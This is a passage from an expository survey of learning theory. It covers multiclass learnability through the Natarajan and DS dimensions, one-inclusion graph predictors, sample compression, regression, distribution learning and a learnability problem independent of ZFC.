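One learner predicts 0 everywhere until an example's label names a set, then adopts that set's rule. Its error exceeds α only if A has probability above α and no example has fallen into A. So, as for thresholds, (1/α)ln(1/β) examples are enough, or 30 at the usual tolerances. Another learner, when it has seen only 0s, guesses that A consists of every unseen point, which fits the data equally well. If the true rule is 0 everywhere and the distribution is uniform, this guess is wrong on every unseen point. The learner's error is at least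 97 percent after 30 examples, and it needs about 2,300 examples to reduce the error to 10 percent.

The same class can be defined on infinitely many points if A is either finite or leaves out only finitely many points. The cautious learner still needs 30 examples. No number of examples is enough for the reckless learner, because for any sample size, some uniform distribution covers so many points that almost all of them remain unseen.

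This could not happen with two labels. For every set of points, the class contains a rule that is right on exactly those points when the truth is 0 everywhere. If the only other label were 1, these rules would shatter the whole domain, and no learner could succeed. Here each rule has its own label for the points it gets wrong, so seeing that label identifies the rule. Daniely and colleagues measure the danger with the *graph dimension*, the size of the largest set of points with a reference labelling such that, for every subset, some rule agrees with the reference on that subset and disagrees everywhere else in the set. They prove that it determines, up to a factor of log(1/α), how many examples the worst data-fitting learner needs. For the class of named sets, it equals the number of points.

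### Cubes and pseudo-cubes

A measure for the best learner has to ignore differences that the labels themselves reveal. Natarajan proposed one in the late 1980s. A class shatters a set in Natarajan's sense if we can choose two different labels for each point so that the class contains every combination of these choices. The *Natarajan dimension*, N, is the size of the largest set the class shatters. With two labels, N is the VC dimension. For the class of named sets, N = 1. Of any two different labels at a point, at least one is the name of a set, and that name fixes the labels of all other points, so the class cannot shatter two points.

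If the number of labels k is finite, a class is learnable exactly when N is finite, and the upper bound on the number of examples contains a factor of log k. This bound is infinite when k is infinite, and whether a finite N is still enough for learning remained an open question for more than thirty years.

In *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (2014), Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz introduced a weaker kind of shattering. A *word* is a list of labels, one for each point. A *pseudo-cube* is a finite, non-empty set of words in which every word has, for every position, a neighbour that differs from it at that position and nowhere else. The *DS dimension*, written DS, is the largest number of points on which the class contains a pseudo-cube. *An Optimal Sauer Lemma Over k-ary Alphabets* (2026) gives a small example with two points, x and y, and six words:

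| Word (label of x, label of y) | Neighbour at x | Neighbour at y |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (3, 2) | (1, 6) |
| (3, 2) | (1, 2) | (3, 4) |
| (3, 4) | (5, 4) | (3, 2) |
| (5, 4) | (3, 4) | (5, 6) |
| (5, 6) | (1, 6) | (5, 4) |
| (1, 6) | (5, 6) | (1, 2) |

Every word has a neighbour at each position, so DS = 2. Natarajan's condition requires two labels for x and two for y that occur in all four combinations. But 1 and 3 share only the partner 2, 3 and 5 share only 4, and 5 and 1 share only 6, so N = 1. If we draw each label as a dot and each word as a line between two dots, the six words form a hexagon, while Natarajan's condition requires a square. With only two labels, the two dimensions are equal, because each word has only one possible neighbour at each position, and moving from neighbour to neighbour reaches all combinations.

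No learner can succeed on a large pseudo-cube, for the same reason that none can on a large shattered set with two labels. If we draw the true word uniformly at random from the pseudo-cube, even a learner that knew every other label would face at least two equally likely labels at an unseen point. This uniform draw requires the pseudo-cube to be finite. *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability* (Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues, 2022) describes an infinite class that is learnable even though every rule in it has a neighbour at every point.

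Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz had proved that a learnable class must have a finite DS dimension. Brukhim and colleagues proved the converse, so a class is learnable if and only if its DS dimension is finite. They also constructed a class with Natarajan dimension 1 and infinite DS dimension, which shows that a finite Natarajan dimension does not guarantee learnability.

Their construction extends the hexagon to higher dimensions. For three points, it tiles a surface with 54 triangles that share 27 corners, and colours the corners with three colours so that each triangle has one corner of each colour. The colours stand for the points, the corners for the labels, and the triangles for the words. Crossing an edge into the next triangle changes exactly one label, so the 54 words form a pseudo-cube. The tiling contains no square with alternating colours, so N = 1. For arbitrarily many points, they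 use a construction of higher-dimensional surfaces that the topologists Januszkiewicz and Świątkowski published in 2003.

### The one-inclusion graph

Fitting the data is not enough, so the proof of learnability needs a different algorithm. It starts from the *one-inclusion graph* predictor, which David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth devised for two labels. For example, the class of named sets on three points, 1, 2 and 3, has eight rules. Suppose the learner has seen the label 0 at points 2 and 3 and must predict the label of point 1.

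1. Put the training points and the new point together and, ignoring the training labels, list every word that the class allows on them. Here there are eight.
2. Group the words that agree on all points but one. The all-0 word and the word for the set {1} differ only at point 1, so they form a group. The all-0 word forms similar groups with the words for {2} and {3}. Every other group contains a single word.
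3. Choose one member of each group as its winner, in such a way that no word loses too often. If the all-0 word wins all three groups, the words for {1}, {2} and {3} lose once each and no other word loses at all.
4. Now read the training labels. They single out the group of words that agree with them, and the prediction is the winner's label at the new point. The labels 0 and 0 at points 2 and 3 leave the all-0 word and the word for {1}. The all-0 word is the winner, so the prediction is 0.

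The words are the vertices of a graph and the groups are its edges, which may join more than two vertices. If the all-0 word had lost all three groups instead, the result would have been the reckless learner's guess.

The m training points and the new point are m + 1 random draws, so each is equally likely to be the new one. The true word belongs to one group for each point, and the predictor errs exactly when the true word loses the group for the new point. Its expected error is therefore at most the largest number of groups that any word loses, divided by m + 1. For named sets, no word needs to lose more than one group, however many points there are, so 9 examples are enough for an expected error of at most 0.1.

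How few losses each word can be limited to depends on the *density* of the graph, which is the average number of losses per word. A group of s words has s − 1 losers whoever wins, so the choice of winners doesn't affect this average. In the example, the four words that share groups have three losses among them, a density of 3/4. Part of the graph may be denser than the whole, so the quantity that matters is the largest density of any finite set of words in the class. Winners can always be chosen so that no word loses more times than this maximum, rounded up.

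### How many examples

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth showed that, with two labels, the density never exceeds the VC dimension. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured in 2014 that, with any number of labels, it is at most a constant times DS. Without a proof of this conjecture, Brukhim and colleagues could guarantee only that the predictor gets at least one of DS + 1 points right. For DS = 10 this allows an error of 91 percent, but boosting, the standard way to combine weak predictors into a strong one, needs an error below one half. They therefore ran the predictor on many small parts of the sample and collected its answers into a short menu that very probably contains the true label. With only p possible labels, some choice of winners keeps the losses below 20N log₂ p. The resulting learner needs on the order of (DS^1.5 + log(1/β))/α examples, up to logarithmic factors. Later work removed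 some of the logarithms, but the power 1.5 remained for four years, while the best lower bound was only proportional to DS.

In November 2026, *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* (Pabbaraju, 2026) proved the conjecture with constant 1, so the density is at most DS. The proof uses linear algebra. Let W be a finite set of words, where each word w has numbers w₁, w₂, … as labels. The real-valued functions on W form a vector space of dimension |W|. *An Optimal Sauer Lemma Over k-ary Alphabets* had shown a few months earlier that products of powers of the labels span this space, even when limited to products that each involve at most DS positions. This holds because W cannot be a pseudo-cube on more than DS positions, so some word has no neighbour at some position. Its labels at the other positions identify it, so a formula that doesn't use that position can distinguish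 it from the other words. Removing the word and repeating the argument gives enough formulas to span the space.

Pabbaraju selects |W| of these products as a basis and, for each position i, counts the basis products that involve i. A product that does not involve i has the same value on all the words in a group for that position, so there can be no more independent products of this kind than groups. The number of basis products that involve i is therefore at least |W| minus the number of groups, which is the number of losers at i. Summed over all positions, the number of losers is at most the total number of positions in the basis products, counted separately for each product. Each of the |W| products involves at most DS positions, so there are at most DS·|W| losers, and dividing by |W| gives the bound on the density. For the words 000, 100, 010 and 001, which have the same structure as the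 example above, the basis is 1, w₁, w₂ and w₃. These products involve three positions in total, and there are three losers.

Combined with a 2023 result on voting, this bound gives the optimal sample complexity, which is of order

(DS + log(1/β))/α.

The learner trains one-inclusion predictors on increasingly long initial stretches of the sample and takes a majority vote. It needs at most 9.64(DS + log(2/β))/α examples, or about 450 for a class with DS = 1, using natural logarithms. The cautious learner above can learn its own class from 30, but the general learner works for every class. The bound has the same form as the one for two labels, with DS in place of the VC dimension.

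In the agnostic setting, both dimensions matter. The optimal number of examples is, up to logarithmic factors,

DS/α + (N + log(1/β))/α².

The learner first uses about DS/α examples to make a short list of plausible labels for each point. The problem then resembles one with few labels, and N determines how many examples the slower comparison between rules needs. For N = 1, DS = 1,000, α = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the formula gives about 140,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The earlier bound, with DS^1.5/α², gives over 300 million.

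### Lists of answers

In some tasks, such as recommending films, a learner may give a short list of answers and succeeds if the right one is on it. On the hexagon, a learner that knows one point's label and may list two labels for the other will always include the right one, since if x has label 3, then y must have 2 or 4. *A Characterization of List Learnability* (2022), by Moses Charikar and Pabbaraju, shows that a version of the DS dimension determines which classes can be learned with lists of ℓ labels. In this version, every word in the pseudo-cube must have at least ℓ neighbours at each position. The paper gives a class whose ordinary DS dimension is infinite but whose dimension for lists of two is 3, so it can be learned with lists of two labels but not with single answers.

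Pabbaraju's proof also covers list learning. The optimal number of examples is again of order (DS + log(1/β))/α, where DS is now the list version, and the list length ℓ affects this bound only through DS. In the agnostic bound, ℓ also multiplies the list version of N in the 1/α² term.

### Could a simpler rule do?

The one-inclusion predictor must consider every labelling that the class allows on the sample, so researchers looked for something closer to fitting the data. One candidate is *local regularization*, in which the learner gives each rule a score at each possible instance before seeing any data. To label an instance, it uses the rule with the lowest score there among those that fit the sample. Because the scores may differ from instance to instance, this is much more flexible than a fixed order of preference. However, *Local Regularization Does Not Characterize Multiclass PAC Learnability*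 (Hou, 2026) shows that it can still fail on a class that is easy to learn.

In Hou's class, an instance records the result of every match in a tournament where each player meets every other once. A rule is a pair of players, and it labels each tournament with the winner of their match. A learner that has seen both players' names among the labels knows the pair, and until then it can predict the one name it has seen. This method takes 37 examples at the usual tolerances, and the class's DS dimension is at most 2.

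Suppose every label so far is v. The true pair contains v, but other pairs with v may also fit the sample, because v won those matches too in every tournament so far. To answer correctly on a new tournament, the scores there should rank the matches that v won ahead of those that v lost, and do the same for every other player, since any player's name might be the one that appears. This is impossible when v beat u, w beat v, and u beat w, because uv must rank ahead of vw for v, vw ahead of wu for w, and wu ahead of uv for u. In a random tournament, a quarter of all triples of players form such a cycle. Hou shows that, for every choice of scores, the average error stays above 0.7 percent at arbitrarily large sample sizes.

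### Compressing a sample

The multiclass results also show how far learning amounts to simplifying the data. In a *sample compression scheme*, a compressor receives any sample that some rule in the class fits, and keeps at most k of its examples, perhaps with a few extra bits. A reconstructor sees only what the compressor kept and must output a rule that labels the whole original sample correctly. For thresholds, k = 1, because the smallest instance with label 1 is enough. For rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, k = 4, with one positive example for each side. For the class of named sets, k = 1, because a single example labelled with a set's name identifies the rule, and an empty message means 0 everywhere.

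Littlestone and Warmuth showed in 1986 that compression to a fixed size implies learning. Once we fix which examples to keep, the output does not depend on the others, so they act as an independent test. For thresholds, m examples can lead to at most m + 1 outputs. A given output with error above α makes no mistakes on its test examples with probability at most e^(−α(m−1)), so the chance of failure is at most (m + 1)e^(−α(m−1)). For α = 0.1, this bound falls below 0.05 at 75 examples, compared with 30 for the direct argument.

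Littlestone and Warmuth also asked the converse question, whether every learnable two-label class has a compression scheme whose size depends only on its VC dimension d. In 1995 Sally Floyd and Warmuth conjectured that a size proportional to d is enough. In 2016 Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff proved the first bound that depends on d alone, by constructing a scheme whose size is exponential in d. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) reduced the size to order d² log² d examples, plus order d log² d extra bits. A team of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model found the proof autonomously. This settles the weaker conjecture that a size polynomial in d is enough. The linear conjecture is still open, and nobody knows of a two-label class that needs more than d labelled examples.

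In the new scheme, the reconstructor uses most of the kept examples only as points, without their labels. These points divide the class into cells of rules that agree on all of them, and the reconstructor takes the first rule of each cell in an order fixed in advance. A class of VC dimension d has at most (s + 1)^d cells on s points. The reconstructor uses about d log d further examples, with their labels, to weight these rules in a vote that labels the whole sample correctly.

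The compressor finds the points in rounds. It maintains a probability distribution over the class that makes few errors at any sample point, and stops when enough of the probability lies on the first rules of the cells. Each round except the last adds on the order of d log d points and raises the entropy of the cells by at least 1/128 of a bit. This entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the cells. It cannot exceed d log₂(s + 1), so the number of rounds is at most on the order of d log d. The output is a weighted vote, which may lie outside the class. *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (2026) gives a scheme whose output always belongs to the class, but its size is again exponential in d.

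Even the weakest form of the conjecture is false when there are infinitely many labels. Pabbaraju showed in 2024 that one learnable class with DS = 1 has no compression scheme of bounded size. The 2026 paper shows that the smallest size that suffices for every class is of order DS·log m for a sample of m examples. A scheme of this size keeps about log m groups, each with order DS examples, and takes a vote of the predictors trained on them.

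### Real-valued answers

A learner that predicts a price or a temperature also has infinitely many possible answers, but a close answer is almost as good as an exact one. Let the labels be numbers between 0 and 1, and let the error be the average distance between the prediction and the true label. Any measure of complexity then has to depend on a scale γ, below which differences are ignored.

Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire introduced such a measure in the 1990s. A class *fat-shatters* a set of points at scale γ if each point can be given a reference level such that, for every way of labelling the points "high" or "low", some function in the class is more than γ above the level at each high point and at least γ below it at each low point. The *fat-shattering dimension* at scale γ is the size of the largest such set. For the non-decreasing functions on a line, it is about 1/(2γ). Some function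 must be high at one point and low at the next without decreasing, so the second level must exceed the first by more than 2γ, and only about 1/(2γ) levels that far apart fit between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.12, the dimension is 4.

Results from the 1990s showed that a class of real-valued functions can be learned from noisy labels, or agnostically, exactly when its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale. When the labels are exact, this condition is sufficient but not necessary. *Optimal Learners for Realizable Regression* (Attias, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a class taken from the earlier work. The instances are divided into blocks, and each function in the class assigns a hidden bit to every block. The function's value at an instance is ¾ times the bit of that instance's block, plus ⅛(b₀ + b₁/2 + b₂/4 + …), a small code that contains all the bits.

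With three blocks and bits 1, 0, 1, the code is ⅛ × 1.25 = 0.15625. The function takes the value 0.90625 on the first and third blocks and 0.15625 on the second. A learner that sees 0.90625 subtracts 0.75 and reads the bits 1, 0, 1 from the remainder, so one example is enough. The code always stays below ¼, so the class fat-shatters a set with one point from each block at scale 0.2, with reference levels of ½. If there are infinitely many blocks, and each function has only finitely many bits equal to 1, the fat-shattering dimension is infinite but one example is still enough. Noise of a few hundredths would hide all but the first few bits of the code, so the learner would have to see an example from almost every block, and no finite number of examples would be enough. In classification, by contrast, wrong labels never make a learnable class unlearnable.

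For exact labels, Attias and colleagues characterized the learnable classes with a dimension based on the one-inclusion graph. A word now loses a group only if the winner's value there differs from its own by more than γ. The dimension at scale γ is the largest n for which there are n points and a finite set of words such that, however the winners are chosen, some word loses more than n/3 times. A class is learnable if and only if this dimension is finite for every γ > 0. This condition is close to a restatement of the learning problem, and it can be hard to check for a given class.

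Learners that simply fit the data again depend on a graph dimension, where two answers now disagree if they differ by more than γ. Høgsgaard, Larsen and Zou (2026), in *The Interplay Between Interpolation and Aggregation in Regression*, studied how much voting helps these learners, measuring error as the probability of missing by more than γ. Training three data-fitting learners on separate samples and taking the median of their answers needs on the order of G/α examples, where G is the graph dimension at scale γ. For some classes, any learner that outputs a single function from the class needs log(1/α) times as many. Using more than three voters doesn't help in the worst case, because a badly chosen learner can be far off at every point missing from its data. A point missing from the whole sample is missing from every voter's data, so all the voters are wrong there together.

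For some learnable classes, no combination of this kind works. Høgsgaard and colleagues construct a class that the method of Attias and colleagues learns with about 1/α examples, up to logarithmic factors. But a learner that combines finitely many functions from the class and always answers within the range of their values can do worse than random guessing, missing by more than γ almost all the time, however large the sample.

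A simpler test for learnability may still exist. Attias and colleagues define a scaled DS dimension, in which neighbouring words must differ by more than γ, and prove that every learnable class has a finite dimension at every scale γ. They conjecture the converse.

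## Learning a probability distribution from unlabelled samples

In the problems so far, every example carries a label or a numerical answer, and the learner predicts the answer for new instances. Here the learner receives only the instances and must describe the distribution that produces them. Statisticians call this density estimation and have studied it for more than a century. *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) adapted Valiant's model to the problem. The learner receives m independent draws from an unknown distribution D, which belongs to a known class of distributions over n-bit strings. It must run in time polynomial in n, 1/α and 1/β and, with probability at least 1 − β, output a distribution within distance α of D.

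The usual distance between two distributions P and Q is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For a fair die and a loaded one that lands on six half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time, the largest difference is in the probability of a six, so the distance is 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3. Total variation also equals half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all outcomes x.

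Kearns and colleagues used a stricter measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the number of extra bits per draw needed to encode draws from D with a code designed for the learner's output. A small divergence implies a small total variation distance, but not the reverse. Some simple classes are unlearnable under the stricter measure. Ashtiani, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Near-optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Learning of Gaussian Mixtures*, prove this for mixtures of two Gaussians (bell curves). Suppose the source draws from a bell curve around 0 nearly all the time, and from one centred far away with a tiny probability. The learner probably never sees a distant draw, so it can't know where to put that probability, and the divergence can be arbitrarily large. In total variation, missing the distant curve adds only its own tiny weight to the error.

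### Generators and evaluators

A learner can output a distribution as a *generator*, which turns random bits into strings with the right frequencies, or as an *evaluator*, which takes a string and returns its probability.

A learner can find both a generator and an evaluator for parity distributions. In such a distribution, each output bit is the parity of a fixed subset of hidden coin tosses. With three hidden tosses r₁, r₂ and r₃, the outputs might be y₁ = r₁ + r₂, y₂ = r₂ + r₃, y₃ = r₁ + r₃ and y₄ = r₃, modulo 2. The learner sees only the outputs. It treats each output bit as a label for the bits before it and runs the elimination method for parities. Here it finds that y₃ = y₁ + y₂ and that the other three bits behave like independent coin tosses. Its generator tosses three coins and computes y₃ from two of them. Its evaluator gives probability 1/8 to each string with y₃ = y₁ + y₂ and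 0 to all others. As with a single parity on uniform inputs, n + 5 draws are enough at the usual confidence.

Suppose each output bit is the OR of up to three hidden tosses of a fair coin. If two outputs are each 0 a quarter of the time, each depends on two tosses. If both are 0 together an eighth of the time, they depend on three tosses in total, so they share one. Kearns and colleagues use such frequencies to reconstruct the whole circuit, up to the names of the tosses, and so learn to generate the distribution perfectly. But computing the probability of a given string can amount to counting the solutions of a logical formula, and nobody expects a fast algorithm for that.

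Evaluators can be hard to learn even when small ones exist. Consider strings whose first n − 1 bits are random and whose last bit is the parity of a hidden subset of them, flipped with probability η. A very simple machine can produce these strings, because as it goes through the bits it only has to remember whether the sum over the subset so far is odd. With an accurate evaluator, we could find the parity for any string x of n − 1 bits by comparing the probabilities of x followed by 0 and x followed by 1. So if noisy parity is hard to learn, no fast algorithm learns such evaluators. For generators, Kearns and colleagues could prove hardness only for the much richer class of distributions that arbitrary polynomial-size circuits produce.

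Kearns and colleagues also describe a class for which the best a fast learner can do seems to be to store its sample and generate new draws from it. Each draw is a number modulo N, where N is the product of two secret primes. With probability r the number is a perfect square modulo N, and otherwise it is a non-square of a kind that nobody knows how to recognise quickly without the primes. The learner therefore has no known quick way to estimate r. But it can pick a stored number at random and multiply it by a random square, which gives a fresh number of the same kind. The proportion of squares in its output is then close to r, even though the learner doesn't know r. They conjecture that no fast learner can produce a generator with a description much shorter than the stored sample.

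### Choosing between candidate distributions

Leaving computing time aside, the basic tool is a test named after the statistician Henry Scheffé. Suppose that a five-sided die follows one of two distributions:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Q | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |

Let A be the set of faces that P makes more likely than Q, here faces 1 and 2. Then P(A) = 0.7 and Q(A) = 0.3, and the difference, 0.4, is the total variation distance between P and Q. The test is to throw the die m times, find the fraction of throws that land in A, and pick the candidate whose probability for A is nearer to that fraction. If 62 of 100 throws land in A, the choice is P. When the die really follows P or Q, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 38 throws are enough for 95 percent confidence.

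The test is still useful when neither candidate is right. Suppose that the true D gives the faces probabilities 0.4, 0.09, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.21. Then D(A) = 0.49, and with many throws the test picks Q, which is at distance 0.51 from D, although P is at distance only 0.21. The ratio of these distances can't get much worse. If the test picks Q, then Q(A) is at least as near to the observed fraction as P(A) is. So the distance between P and Q, which is P(A) − Q(A), is at most twice the gap between P(A) and the observed fraction. If sampling error is at most α/2, that gap is at most the distance from P to D plus α/2. By the triangle inequality, the distance from Q to D is then at most three times the distance from P to D, plus α.

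The argument extends to a finite class H of candidates. There is one set A for each pair of candidates, and the learner estimates the probability of all these sets from the same sample. It then outputs the candidate whose worst disagreement with the estimates is smallest. The reasoning for two candidates applies to the output and the best candidate, and shows that the output's distance from D is at most three times the smallest possible, plus α. By Hoeffding's inequality, this holds with probability at least 1 − β when

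m ≥ (2/α²)(2 ln|H| + ln(1/β)).

At α = 0.1 and β = 0.05 this makes 3,363 draws for a thousand candidates and 6,126 for a million.

### Gaussians and their mixtures

No finite grid covers the class of Gaussians, because the centre can lie anywhere and the width can be anything. Ashtiani and colleagues reduce the infinitely many candidates to finitely many by using sample points as part of each candidate's description. Their argument adapts the sample compression schemes for labelling rules. The compressor, now called an encoder, is also given D. As before, it sends a few sample points and a few extra bits, from which a fixed decoder must rebuild D approximately.

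Three points are enough in one dimension. Suppose D has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and the draws are 11.4, 9.1 and 12.6.

1. The difference between the first two draws, divided by √2, is 1.626. This is typically of the same order as the standard deviation. The encoder adds the multiplier that turns it into 2, rounded to 1.23.
2. The third draw lies 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, so the encoder adds the offset −1.3.
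3. The decoder multiplies 1.626 by 1.23 to get a standard deviation of 2.00. It then moves 1.3 of these down from 12.6 and gets a mean of 10.00.

The learner has no encoder, because nobody knows D, but it can run the decoder on every message that an encoder might have sent. With multipliers up to 10 and offsets from −3 to 3, in steps of 0.01, there are 601,000 messages for the three points. For about 91 percent of samples, one of these messages gives a Gaussian within 0.03 of D. The learner then uses the Scheffé method on about 5,900 fresh draws to choose among the candidates, and its error is at most 3 × 0.03 + 0.1 = 0.19. Finer steps and more initial draws make the error and the chance of failure as small as we like. *Some techniques in density estimation* (2018) gives a shorter code, with two sample points and no extra bits, if the encoder can choose from order 1/α draws. With that many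 draws, there is probably one very near one standard deviation below the mean and another very near one standard deviation above it, and two such points determine the Gaussian.

A Gaussian in k dimensions has a centre and an ellipsoid that describes its spread. Order k log k draws give a rough sketch of that ellipsoid, and the encoder writes the centre and the axes as combinations of these points, using about k² coefficients, each rounded to a few bits. The logarithm of the number of messages is therefore of order k², up to logarithmic factors, and choosing among the candidates takes order k²/α² draws.

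For a mixture of r Gaussians, the message simply contains one code for each Gaussian, together with the rounded weights. The encoder ignores any Gaussian whose weight is far below α/r, and a sample about r/α times as large contains enough points from each of the others. The learner doesn't know which Gaussian produced which point, but it doesn't need to, since it tries every choice of points anyway. The total is of order

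rk²/α²,

up to logarithmic factors, or 50,000 draws for five Gaussians in ten dimensions at α = 0.1 if we ignore the constants. An earlier method split the whole sample into r groups in every possible way. The logarithm of its number of candidates was itself of order rk²/α², so its sample size grew as 1/α⁴.

Ashtiani and colleagues also prove that no method can use substantially fewer samples. Even for r = 1, there are about 2^(ck²) Gaussians, for some constant c, that lie at least 2α apart, and each sample gives only about α² bits of information about which one produced it. However, the method's running time is exponential in rk².

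### Why no dimension exists

One number, d, determines how many examples are needed to learn a class of labelling rules. Researchers spent decades looking for a similar number for classes of distributions. *Impossibility of Characterizing Distribution Learning* (Lechner and Ben-David, 2023) proved that there is none.

The building block is a distribution that puts weight 1 − w on the point 0 and spreads the remaining w evenly over an unknown set A of whole numbers between 1 and N. A learner allowed an error of w needs no data, since it can answer "always 0". To reach an error of w/8, it has to know much of A, which takes at least N/4 draws. With w = 0.1 and N = 4,000, reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.0125 raises the number of draws needed from 0 to at least 1,000.

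A larger class contains such distributions for all the weights w = 8/i, with i = 8, 9, 10 and so on, and a separate limit Nᵢ for each i. This class is learnable however fast the Nᵢ grow, because at accuracy α the learner can treat every distribution with a small enough weight as "always 0". Only finitely many others remain, so the Scheffé method works. But reaching error 1/i takes at least Nᵢ/4 draws. So for any function g, choosing Nᵢ > 4g(i) gives a learnable class that needs more than g(i) draws for error 1/i.

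No dimension with values 1, 2, 3, … can determine the sample complexity. If one did, each value v would have a bound f_v(i) on the number of draws that classes of dimension v need for error 1/i, at a fixed confidence. Let g(i) be one more than the largest of f₁(i), …, fᵢ(i), so that g(i) > f_v(i) whenever i ≥ v. The learnable class that needs more than g(i) draws then violates every bound, so no value of the dimension fits it. This can't happen with labelling rules, because the number of examples grows in the same way with 1/α for every learnable class.

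Lechner and Ben-David show that no test of the same form as finite VC dimension can even separate learnable classes of distributions from unlearnable ones. The VC test is a list of statements, "the class shatters d points" for each d, and a class is unlearnable exactly when all of them hold. Each statement has a finite proof, namely 2^d rules from the class. Suppose there were such a list for distributions. Let Hᵢ contain every distribution with w = 1/i, for all finite sets A. Each Hᵢ is unlearnable, so it satisfies every statement on the list. From each Hᵢ, take the finitely many distributions that prove the i-th statement, and combine them into one class. This class satisfies every statement, so it should be unlearnable. But it is learnable, because at any accuracy all except finitely many of its members are close to "always 0".

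The same theorems hold for real-valued functions. They rule out summing up all scales in one number, but they are consistent with the fat-shattering dimension, which assigns a separate number to each scale.

### Learnable but not robustly learnable

For labelling rules, the reduction of Hopkins and colleagues turns a learner for clean data into one for the agnostic setting. For distributions, a learner for clean data does not always yield an agnostic one. *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (Ben-David, Bie and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a class in which each distribution has a number j and a finite set A. The distribution puts weight 1 − 1/j on a point common to the whole class and weight 1/j³ on an *indicator* point that belongs to it alone and so identifies it. It spreads the rest, slightly less than 1/j, evenly over A.

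If an indicator appears in the sample, the learner identifies the distribution exactly. Otherwise it outputs the distribution that always gives the common point. At α = 0.1, this output is accurate enough whenever j is 10 or more. For smaller j, the indicator has weight above 1/1,000, so it appears among 3,000 draws with 95 percent probability.

Suppose someone removes the indicator before the learner draws its sample. For j = 10, this takes away only a thousandth of the probability. The learner is left with the building block of the previous argument with an unlimited set A, and no number of draws brings the error below about 0.012, twelve times the probability removed. For j = 100, removing one millionth leads to an error of at least 0.00125, or 1,250 times as much. A robust learner's error may exceed α only by a constant times the corruption, and no constant is large enough here. Something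 similar happened with the real-valued functions that had a code hidden in their far decimal places. A class of two-label rules can't be learnable only because of such a clue, since under some distributions the informative instance never appears.

Added data do less harm than missing data. If a fraction of the draws comes from a foreign source, the learner can run an algorithm designed for clean data on every large subset of the sample, since at least one of these subsets contains no foreign draws. A sample of 100 has at most 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, and choosing among that many candidate distributions takes about 28,000 further draws. The error is at most three times the contaminated fraction, plus a term that shrinks to zero as the data grow. Ben-David, Bie and colleagues prove that this works for every learnable class if the adversary fixes the contamination before the sample is drawn. The guarantee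 fails for some learnable classes if the adversary sees the sample before adding points, according to *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025).

### A problem that the axioms do not settle

The usual axioms of mathematics do not determine whether a learner exists for one learning problem. *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2019) calls this problem *estimating the maximum*, or EMX. The learner knows a family of sets and sees draws from an unknown distribution P. It must output a set from the family whose probability is within α of the largest possible. In the paper's example, the family consists of all finite sets of real numbers, and P can be any distribution on finitely or countably many numbers. Some finite set always has probability close to 1, so the learner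 has to find a finite set that will contain most future draws.

This is easy if the draws are whole numbers 0, 1, 2, …, because the learner can output every number up to the largest it has seen. By the argument for thresholds, 30 draws are enough at the usual tolerances. The method needs an order in which every number has only finitely many predecessors, and the real numbers have no such order.

Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues translate the problem into a game. Alice gets a finite set S of real numbers and sends Bob a few of them. Bob must answer with a finite set that contains all of S. For whole numbers, Alice sends the largest. For real numbers, the outcome depends on how many there are. The *continuum hypothesis* is the statement that no infinite set is larger than the whole numbers and smaller than the real numbers. If it is true, the real numbers have an order, very different from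 the usual one, in which each number has only countably many predecessors. Then two numbers are enough:

1. Alice sends the member x of S that comes last in this order.
2. All other members of S are predecessors of x, and Alice and Bob have agreed in advance on a numbered list of these. Alice also sends the member y that stands furthest down the list.
3. Bob answers with x and everything on the list down to y.

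A learner can use a strategy for the game by taking 19 draws, forming Bob's answer for each of the 171 pairs, and outputting the union of those answers. If a twentieth number is drawn, two of the twenty are enough for Bob to recover all twenty, so the union misses the new draw only if it is one of those two. Each of the twenty is equally likely to have been drawn last, as in the argument for the one-inclusion predictor, so the average error is at most 2/20.

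When Alice holds two real numbers and sends Bob one of them, no strategy guarantees that his finite answer contains both. Suppose one did, and take a countably infinite set X of real numbers. Bob's answers to the members of X are finite, so together they contain only countably many numbers, and some real number y is in none of them. If Alice holds y and a member x of X, she can't send x, because Bob's answer to x lacks y. She must therefore send y for every x in X, so Bob's answer to y must contain all of X, which is impossible because the answer is finite.

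Repeating this step shows that each next larger infinite size requires one more number. If only finitely many infinite sizes are smaller than that of the real numbers, Alice never needs more than a fixed quantity of numbers, and the class is learnable. If infinitely many are smaller, the quantity she needs has no bound, and the class is not learnable. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen proved that the standard axioms, known as ZFC, can neither refute nor prove the continuum hypothesis. The axioms also permit infinitely many sizes between that of the integers and that of the real numbers. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, prefers to call the question "independent" of the axioms and to keep "undecidable" for questions that no computer program can answer.

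One reply is that the result has little bearing on algorithms, because the learner in the theorem may be any function from samples to finite sets. The strange order on the real numbers exists if the continuum hypothesis holds, but nobody has a procedure for finding a number's place in it. A computer receives numbers in finitely many bits, and only countably many numbers can be written that way, so the simple method for whole numbers applies whatever the axioms. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues accept that the case may never arise in practice. They take it as evidence that the general definition of learnability is fragile, because that definition gives different answers in different versions of set theory.

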